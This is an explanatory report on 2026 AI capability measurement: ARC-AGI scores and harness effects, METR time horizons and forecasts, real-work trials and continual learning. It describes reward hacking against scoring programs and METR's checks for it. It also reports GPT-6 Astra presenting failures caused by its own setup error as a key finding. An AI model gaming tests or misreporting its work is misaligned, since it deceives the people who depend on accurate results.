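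| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Under 1%, all frontier models, March 2026 | 100% with an adapted harness and 70.3% with the standard one, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

The 95.8% comes from ARC Prize figures that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3, ahead of Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 81.2% for Fable 5.2 in results published on 4 December.

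The foundation describes all the games as solvable by people, meaning that at least two of ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones used for official scores. Both leading models are probably well above the average tester, even on the standard harness.

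### What produced the gains

Longer reasoning produced the first large gain on these puzzles. The foundation reports that even in March 2026, the newest models did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without it. Developers train models to reason this way largely through reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers can be checked, and ARC puzzles are such tasks. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the gain came from better general reasoning and how much from practice on similar puzzles.

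Competition entrants relied more on training during the test. The system adjusts its weights on the test puzzles' example pairs, then predicts the missing outputs. This method produced the 53.5% in 2024, and NVIDIA's team combined it with artificially generated puzzles to win in 2025 with 24% on ARC-AGI-2. The method works even for tiny models. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that reached 44% on the public puzzles after being trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

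Other systems repeatedly revise their answers. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one built by the company Poetiq. The system has a language model write code for each puzzle, runs the code, checks the result and repairs mistakes. ARC Prize called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won the competition's grand prize with a score of 91.25% on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Faisal attributes the 2026 gains to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test.

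Poetiq's method comes closest to Chollet's proposal, since it searches for a program and tests it. Reasoning models match the proposal less closely. An analysis on programmer Simon Willison's blog describes o3 as "deep learning-guided program search", but its "programs" are chains of thought in ordinary language, which nothing executes exactly. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September 2026 model, went further. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play and planning moves.

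Chollet was therefore right that recall would not be enough and that a solver would have to build something new for each puzzle. But he was wrong, or at least premature, in thinking that developers would need to write the language and basic concepts by hand. Purely symbolic search can still solve some puzzles. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, report 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without a neural network, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combining their program with NVIDIA's neural system raised the score on the competition leaderboard to 31.53%. That is far below the best language models, but the improvement suggests that the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

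### How the harness changes a score

A harness is the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and instructions during a test. In the original ARC-AGI-3 harness, the model lost its private reasoning after every action. It could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the model also lost the oldest part.

In July 2026 OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced one-sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again on every turn.

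According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded by accepting general-purpose settings that any customer can use and ruling out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark. This distinction is sensible because, in the foundation's own tests, a harness that researchers at Duke University had tuned on a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

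ARC Prize has since reported two scores. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. GPT-6 Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort show how much this matters:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
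| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal with the standard harness, perhaps because the model had to reconstruct what it had lost, but made almost no difference with the adapter. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that ARC Prize revised five of its metrics after publication, though the headline scores she reports are 62.7% and 99.9%.

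Her title is an overstatement. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 38.3% with similar settings on easier games, so much of the improvement must have come from the model. The standard score is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but the adapted score is better evidence of whether AI systems can now learn an unfamiliar game, because people also remember their plans between moves.

### A solved weakness or a learned test

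The adapted results are good evidence that models have overcome the weakness Chollet described. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, in games whose rules nobody had explained to it. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team attributes AI's recent results in mathematics, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, to the same abilities to set goals, plan, remember and explore.

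Efficiency in actions is only part of Chollet's definition. The score doesn't account for any of the experience a model gained before the game began, which is what he wanted researchers to control for. It also leaves out monetary cost. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 to $21 per game.

The games also cover a narrow range of problems. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) classes ARC as a test of visual and spatial analogy, which falls well short of scientific reasoning with explicit hypotheses. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the worry that such a test measures only aptitude at one class of puzzle. Chollet asked in 2019 whether the scores predict anything else. That question still needs a statistical answer, which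 a few famous proofs don't provide.

Another possibility is that models learned the test. While checking Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation noticed that the model's reasoning used ARC's number code for colours, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. ARC data was evidently prominent in its training. A developer can also have a model repeatedly invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, few of the hidden test puzzles would still be very new to the model. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, intentionally or not.

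This explanation is weaker for ARC-AGI-3. Its designers kept 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones. To check that games were novel, they also tested whether one program could solve two games in at most half the combined length of two separate programs. Developers could still have trained models on thousands of invented games in the same style. That would teach general habits, such as trying each key and watching what moves, but a model would still have to work out the rules of each new game. By Chollet's definition, such practice makes the score less impressive, though the model would still have gained a real skill.

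### Enlarged puzzles

Some of the early failures may have had little to do with reasoning. In *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, an engineer writing as anokas took 39 puzzles that OpenAI's o1-mini had solved on the first try and enlarged the grids without changing the logic. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) conclude that the remaining problem was probably perception, since a person would hardly notice the difference.

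The experiment shows that grid size mattered, but perception is only one possible reason. Doubling the width and height of a 10-by-10 grid turns 100 cells into 400, and every cell of the answer has to be right. A model that writes each cell correctly with probability 0.999 gets the whole small grid right 90% of the time and the large one only 67%, even if it interprets both grids correctly. Choosing only puzzles the model had solved also exaggerates the drop, because some of those successes were probably lucky. Neither effect seems large enough to explain a fall from 39 to 8.

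*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) supports the view that models often fail these puzzles because of errors in perception. Models received three sets of ARC-like puzzles as images, and a manual check of their reasoning traced about 80% of failures to errors in identifying what was in the picture. The finding may not apply to the official ARC puzzles, which were not in these sets and which models often receive as text.

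The ARC Prize Foundation rejects the idea that poor perception explains the failures on ARC-AGI-3. It argues that Opus 4.6 could not have scored 97.1% on one game with the Duke harness if it had been unable to read the screen. But that harness let the model run Python code on its record of past screens, so the model may have relied partly on code to read them. Poor perception probably causes a good share of the failures on large grids and a smaller share of those in the games, where losing track of earlier reasoning was a bigger problem.

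### What a harder version proves

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as designed to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". For ARC-AGI-3, the designers kept games that people could finish and that random play almost never solved. The published criteria did not require that models fail each game, but the designers used early trials with AI systems to guide the design, and they chose the new format to expose abilities that the older versions had not tested.

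A near-zero score when a test launches is partly a result of designers choosing tasks that models fail. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of task that people find easy. If a designer builds a test only from the kinds that models fail, models will score zero whether they fail at 50 of the 1,000 or at 900. The score proves that such tasks exist, which is worth knowing, but it can't show how common they are or how much they matter for useful work.

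The later scores are more informative because the designers fixed the tasks before the newer models arrived. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for models for about five years, ARC-AGI-2 for less than two, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months, until a model with the provider adapter nearly completed it. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, and today's models will presumably do badly on it at first. If its designers one day search hard for tasks that are easy for people but difficult for models and find none, that will be better evidence of general intelligence than a perfect score on any one version.

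## Long tasks and forecasts from a trend

A model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game may still fail at a job that takes a person a week. AI agents are models that use tools to act over many steps. They often have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out any single step, according to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR, the evaluation group whose task-length figures appeared earlier, developed a way to measure this. Forecasters extend the trend in its measurements to predict when AI will be able to do a month or a year of work unaided.

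### Errors that nobody repairs

At 99% reliability per step, a model has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps, but that assumes nobody fixes its mistakes. If a model makes an error on a share e of its steps, then notices and repairs a share c of those errors, its chance of completing n steps is

(1 − e × (1 − c))^n

If e is 1% and c is 90%, the model completes 100 steps 90% of the time and 1,000 steps 37% of the time. Catching nine in ten mistakes therefore helps as much as making one-tenth as many. Models seem to have improved in both ways. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the growth in the length of tasks that models can complete mainly to their being more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, reasoning logically and using tools.

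If the risk of a fatal error were the same in every minute of a task, the chance of success would fall exponentially with the task's length, with a fixed half-life. A model with a 50% chance of completing a five-hour task would have an 80% chance of completing a 1.6-hour task and a 99% chance of completing a task of about four minutes. Toby Ord examined this idea in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025).

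The half-life doesn't quite fit Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 17 hours. A half-life of 17 hours implies 80% success on tasks of five and a half hours, but METR found that level of success at about three hours. One likely reason is that some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

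### How METR measures a time horizon

METR measures the difficulty of a task by the time it takes a skilled person. It works out a model's time horizon in five steps:

1. METR assembles tasks that software can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Version 1.1 of its suite has 228 tasks, which take people from about a second to more than 20 hours.
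2. Professionals with an average of about five years' experience do the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks it lacks usable timings and relies on an expert's estimate.
3. The model attempts each task about six times, with tools and a limit on time and text. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
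4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic. As a formula,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives an 80% horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). The figures for Mythos imply a β of about 0.8. With that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of five hours has a 78% chance on a one-hour task, a 36% chance on a ten-hour task and an 80% horizon of 53 minutes.

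A five-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had no background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

A set of short tasks also does not count as one long task. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could share the work. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

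### Extending the trend to November 2026

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they noted that growth might have accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 4.8 hours. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, it estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These rates give very different forecasts of the horizon a year after Opus 4.5's release.

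| Doubling time | Period behind the estimate | Growth in a year | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 3.3-fold | 16 hours |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 6.9-fold | 33 hours |
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 17-fold | 83 hours |

The slowest forecast soon looked too slow. Claude Mythos reached about 17 hours in the spring of 2026, when the three trends predicted roughly 7, 10 and 14 hours.

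METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, though models did less well on tasks that need judgement, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Press reports put the longest time horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at 3.6 months.

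A working week of 40 hours is two and a half times the 16 hours forecast from the seven-month trend and slightly more than the forecast from the 131-day trend. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the enlarged suite ran from about half the estimate to 2.3 times it. If the new figure is equally uncertain, the true horizon could be from 21 to 91 hours. That range includes the forecasts from both faster trends but excludes the seven-month forecast. The match is only approximate, because METR measured the starting point and the result with different sets of tasks.

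### How uncertain the hours are

METR has the least data on the long tasks that now matter most. Of the 228 tasks in version 1.1, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. None takes longer than 30 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours on this suite are unreliable, and this warning applies to the figure for Mythos. The interval was wide even for Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes on the enlarged suite, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. On the old suite, the top of the interval had been 1,268 minutes.

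The choice of tasks can also change the trend. Switching to the enlarged suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Horizon estimates also depend on the fitted curve. In a review of its own method, METR reported that fixing a statistical mistake had lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizons by up to 100%.

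METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although the model sometimes failed very easy tasks. METR then refitted the curve as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours, even though the assumed record was better than the real one. This happened because a few failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length.

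A few tasks can have a similar effect. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because this removed a handful of research-engineering tasks on which it had done well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Errors in the human times could make the horizon estimates too high or too low. METR reckons that about 80% of the expert estimates are within a factor of four of the true task length. Correcting for this noise might reduce the leading horizons by around 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%.

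The same analysis found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor, the trend line on a logarithmic chart moves up or down but keeps its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, which shifts a forecast date by about five months at 131 days per doubling. It is therefore safer to use METR's results to forecast growth than to claim that a particular model can do 12 hours of work.

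Errors that vary with task length don't cancel out in this way. For example, METR may have assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. They would finish faster, so those tasks would look too short and the measured growth would be too slow. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this.

### Whether the trend comes from the method

Doubling the horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. They found that difficulty for AI barely changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

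Models crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4, at about four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about an hour. Some of the apparent speed of progress in those years may therefore be an effect of the scale. This objection doesn't apply to later gains, because the relationship is close to linear above 30 minutes.

A more sweeping criticism is that METR's method guarantees the trend. *How to game the METR plot* argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, almost any new model that solves one more task will appear to continue the exponential line, especially as METR tends to add only models likely to extend the frontier. This helps to explain why small gains on long tasks can add many hours to a horizon, but not why the gains arrived at regular intervals. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the steady growth over time is a real finding.

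In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable models fit the data equally well but disagreed strongly about what would come next. Forecasters who expect the doublings to speed up can therefore use the same evidence as those who expect them to stay regular.

### Cheating and reliability

A model can pass a test without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to look for suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide whether to change the score. When METR enlarged its task suite, it also removed or repaired some tasks that were easy to hack.

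The reviewers have to decide how to score a hacked run. Counting it as a success overstates the model's ability, while counting it as a failure may understate what the model could have done without hacking. This choice matters most for the longest tasks, where a few results can move a time horizon by hours, as they did for Opus 4.6.

The required reliability makes an even larger difference. Few employers would hand over a task that the model fails half the time, and the 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% one. For Mythos, the 80% horizon was three hours and the 50% horizon was 17 hours, a gap of about two and a half doublings. METR has found that both horizons grow at similar rates. If that continues, with a doubling time of 131 days, models would reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length roughly 11 months after they reach 50%.

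The 80% horizon is also a weaker measurement. METR (2026) explains that its curve has too few parameters to fit the high and low success rates separately. A model's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the model improves on tasks it rarely completes.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because an accurate one would require many more very short tasks. The logistic curve through Mythos's other two figures gives about three minutes. This is close to the four minutes quoted earlier, so the four-minute figure probably reflects the shape of the curve more than any direct measurement. If that figure is right, models would take almost three years to go from 50% to 99% reliability on tasks of a given length.

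### Software tasks and real work

METR's tasks are weighted towards work that developers can most easily train models to do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that progress had recently accelerated on three measures of capability, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers had targeted both fields, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

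METR has seen similar exponential growth in other fields, but the time horizons can be much longer or shorter. It expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic tests did.

Ramez Naam (2026) thinks the gap is large enough to discredit the best-known forecasts. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, compared with central estimates of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which are 133 and 177 times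 shorter.

The comparison has weaknesses. Naam's 26.7 hours is an estimate based on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, which critics said might be a poor basis. They also suggested that some of the companies' internal tasks were impossible. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain a hundredfold gap, so the evidence is strong that METR's hours don't carry over to everyday research work.

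Epoch AI's staff tested models on tasks from their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) report that the two best of six models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria they apply to employees. They stress that a task scored at 65% has still failed, because a person has to find and correct the mistakes.

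One of those mistakes shows why this takes expertise. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader who didn't check the setup could easily have believed it.

Epoch AI repeated the trial in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met Epoch AI's employee standard, including the two that lead its capabilities index. The result understates progress a little, because a test that drops tasks once models master them leaves only the tasks they still fail. Epoch AI had already dropped one task, making basic charts, after Fable 5.1 began to do it acceptably on most first tries.

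Results on the Remote Labor Index are more encouraging. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real paid freelance projects and counted how often their work was at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

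This is faster than expected from METR's trend. With β at 0.8 on a logistic curve, making the horizon eight times longer multiplies the odds of success by a little over five. That is roughly the growth from Opus 4.5's horizon to a working week, and it would have raised the score from 2.5% to only about 12%. Freelance projects may have a different slope, and developers may have started training models on similar work. Even so, the result counts against the idea that progress on other paid work has lagged behind progress on software tasks.

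The two trials of real work can be reconciled because a freelance project comes with a brief for an outsider, much like METR's tasks, while an Epoch AI employee has to know how the organisation likes things done. Given many examples of Epoch AI's style, Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one. Current models seem to be much better at work that someone can fully describe in advance.

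### Forecasting without knowing the remedy

A trend forecast doesn't depend on which remedy will work. Since 2019, developers have trained larger models, applied reinforcement learning to verifiable tasks and given models better tools, and the time horizon has kept growing. Someone who extends the trend assumes that this mix of improvements will continue, which is reasonable while many teams are trying many methods, because the failure of any one method need not stop progress.

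Such a forecast can also be roughly right despite a large error in the starting point. If METR's horizons are ten times too long, a predicted level arrives 3.3 doublings late, which is 23 months with a seven-month doubling time and 14 months with a 131-day one.

The doubling time matters more the further ahead one looks. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026, task length must double twice to reach a working month of 160 hours. That would happen around June 2027 if doublings take 3.6 months and in January 2028 if they take seven. Both dates fall well within the five years that Kwa and colleagues allowed in March 2025 for AI to reach month-long software tasks. At the same rates, task length would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in mid-2028 or early 2030.

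These dates apply to 50% success on tasks like METR's. An employer can't use them to predict which parts of a month-long job AI will still get wrong. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks may account for much of the recent acceleration, and developers could exhaust its easy gains before any slowdown appears on the chart. Long jobs may also require continual learning, which this training doesn't provide.

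## Learning after training has ended

People usually get better at a long job as they do it, but a language model's weights stay frozen after training. Demis Hassabis included this lack of continual learning in his list of gaps, and the "Definition of AGI" roadmap gave GPT-5 zero for storing long-term memories.

An assistant might prepare reports for the same employer for six months. The employer wants the figures before the text. One client objects to rounded numbers, although the others prefer them. In the fourth month, the employer changes the rule on who approves reports. Most of this is never written down, but a good human assistant learns it from corrections.

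### Learning, recall and retraining

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, puts the idea into one formula:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for anything saved outside them, such as notes and files, and e for the new experience. U is the procedure that uses e to update θ, s or both. If the weights are frozen, θ′ equals θ and only s can change. The definition also requires that later work improves and useful earlier abilities remain.

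Remembering a conversation isn't enough to count as learning from it. An assistant might be able to quote a client's complaint about rounding and still round the numbers in the next report. Benchmarks such as LoCoMo test only recall.

In periodic retraining, a developer collects data from many sources, trains a new version of the model and releases it months later. That version may write better reports in general, but it still won't know a particular employer's habits. The interval can be much shorter. *Continuous learning for agents is splitting into two worlds* (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to turn its model's attempts into new training data. But if such a loop trains a single model for all customers, it will mostly teach the model what those customers have in common.

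### Why new training damages old skills

If developers keep training an assistant on each week's corrections, improving one skill can damage another, because the same weights support many skills. In 1989 researchers showed that training a network on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

A model with two weights is enough to show this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs. In Task A, both inputs are 1 and the correct output is 2. In Task B, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0, and the correct output is 3.

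| Training | Weights | Output on A (should be 2) | Output on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 3, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A, then B with a penalty for changing the weights | 2, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| A and B together | 3, −1 | 2 | 3 |

Training on B raises the first weight to 3, which ruins the answer to A. A penalty for moving away from the old weights protects A somewhat, but the model then learns B only halfway. Researchers call the capacity to learn new things plasticity and the capacity to keep old ones stability, and a larger penalty gives more stability and less plasticity. The last row shows that this model has room for both tasks. Training reached the right weights when it included examples of A alongside those of B, a method known as replay.

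Replay requires keeping the old data and paying to process it again. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) describes a case at the engineering company Bosch, where this was often infeasible because the machines produced too much sensor data. Bosch had introduced 25 product configurations over five years, and its models had to learn each new one without getting worse at the others. Continual learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary further training and a separate model for each configuration.

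So forgetting is manageable in a narrow model whose old tasks are known and easy to test. A language model has thousands of skills that nobody has listed, and a developer can't easily check all of them after every update.

### Separating experience from ability

An assistant that writes good reports in its sixth month of use may have been able to write them on the first day. To detect learning, researchers have to compare a system that has had the experience with an otherwise identical one that hasn't. The order of the tasks also matters, because experience can only help if later tasks have something in common with earlier ones.

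Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, built "compositional" streams of tasks in coding, research and language reasoning, where a later task can reuse a partial solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working from an earlier one. The researchers compared these streams with naive ones, where nothing guarantees any overlap between tasks. The compositional streams showed much more clearly how memory designs differ in their ability to take in new lessons. On naive streams and separate held-out tasks, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse.

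A public table of Shu and colleagues' coding results lists 66.7% accuracy on a compositional stream and 44.5% on a naive one. The streams may also differ in difficulty, so the 22-point gap doesn't measure learning.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) sets six sequences of problems, in fields from software engineering to disease forecasting. Each sequence has a hidden pattern that a model could not have learned in training. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. Halfway through, the database's table names and formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

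The benchmark runs each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. The normalised gain is

gain = (reward with experience − reward from fresh starts) / (maximum reward − reward from fresh starts)

Suppose an agent uses 12 queries per question when it starts fresh, for a reward of 0.2, and six when it has experience, for a reward of 0.6. If the maximum reward is 1, the agent has gained 0.4 of a possible 0.8, or 50%. A stronger agent that needs six queries either way also earns 0.6, but its gain is zero.

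Asawa and colleagues tested twelve systems built on models from late 2025 and early 2026. These eight show the main comparisons:

| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code, which summarises long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
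| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $49.60 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

The best system captured only about a quarter of the available improvement. Asawa and colleagues also conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. That is too sweeping, since Mem0 and the full history had almost the same gain with GPT-5.4. The conclusion is better supported for ACE and the notepad, which gained less than half as much as the full history with that model.

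The leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page still lists only the original twelve systems, so it has no scores for models such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Longer context windows

The most direct remedy is a context window that holds everything the assistant has seen. The assistant would have every earlier draft and correction available when writing a new report, so nobody would have to decide in advance which details mattered.

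Months of work can be too long to fit in a model's context window. If messages, drafts and files come to 40,000 tokens a day, they add up to 5.2 million tokens in six months (130 working days). They would fill a window of one million tokens in five weeks. A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so reading n tokens from scratch takes about n²/2 comparisons. Reading 5.2 million tokens therefore takes about 27 times as many comparisons as reading one million.

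TBPN Digest's *why continual learning—not raw intelligence—is the real bottleneck to AGI* (2025) summarises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that this rules out simply scaling up. He thought going from 2 million tokens to a billion was implausible without a new architecture. By the same formula, that increase would take 250,000 times as many comparisons. The calculation makes current systems look slightly worse than they are, because they store intermediate results for old tokens instead of reprocessing the whole history for each new one. But the memory these results take up grows in proportion to the history's length, and each new token still has to be compared with all of them.

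Six months of office work recorded as text would need far less than a billion tokens, though video would need more. The harder problem may be getting a model to use a long history well. Asawa and colleagues found that agents with their full history relied too much on recent problems. Agents also held on to mistaken early beliefs after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

To separate these failures, they divided the gain into two parts. Stability is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when an agent has only its older experience to draw on. Plasticity is the gain on the problems that follow, once it has had feedback under the new conditions. GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, even with its full history in context. In the reporting job, an assistant like that might quickly learn the new approval rule but stop putting figures first, even though every relevant correction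 was still in its context.

### Notes that a model writes and retrieves

Notes take up much less room. After a task, the model or a separate program writes down what seems worth keeping, and before a later task the software adds the notes that look relevant to the context window. Coding agents already work this way. *SCLATE* (2026) describes automatic memory in Anthropic's Claude Code. *SWE-Bench-CL and the Continual Learning Gap* (2026) sets out a scheme for OpenAI's Codex that combines automatic notes with a file of instructions that people review every quarter. The automatic notes expire after 90 days, and their content is lost unless someone has copied it into the file.

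*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. The main advantage is that adding a note to memory does not alter the model's other skills, whereas updating its weights can make it forget them. People can also read, correct or delete a note.

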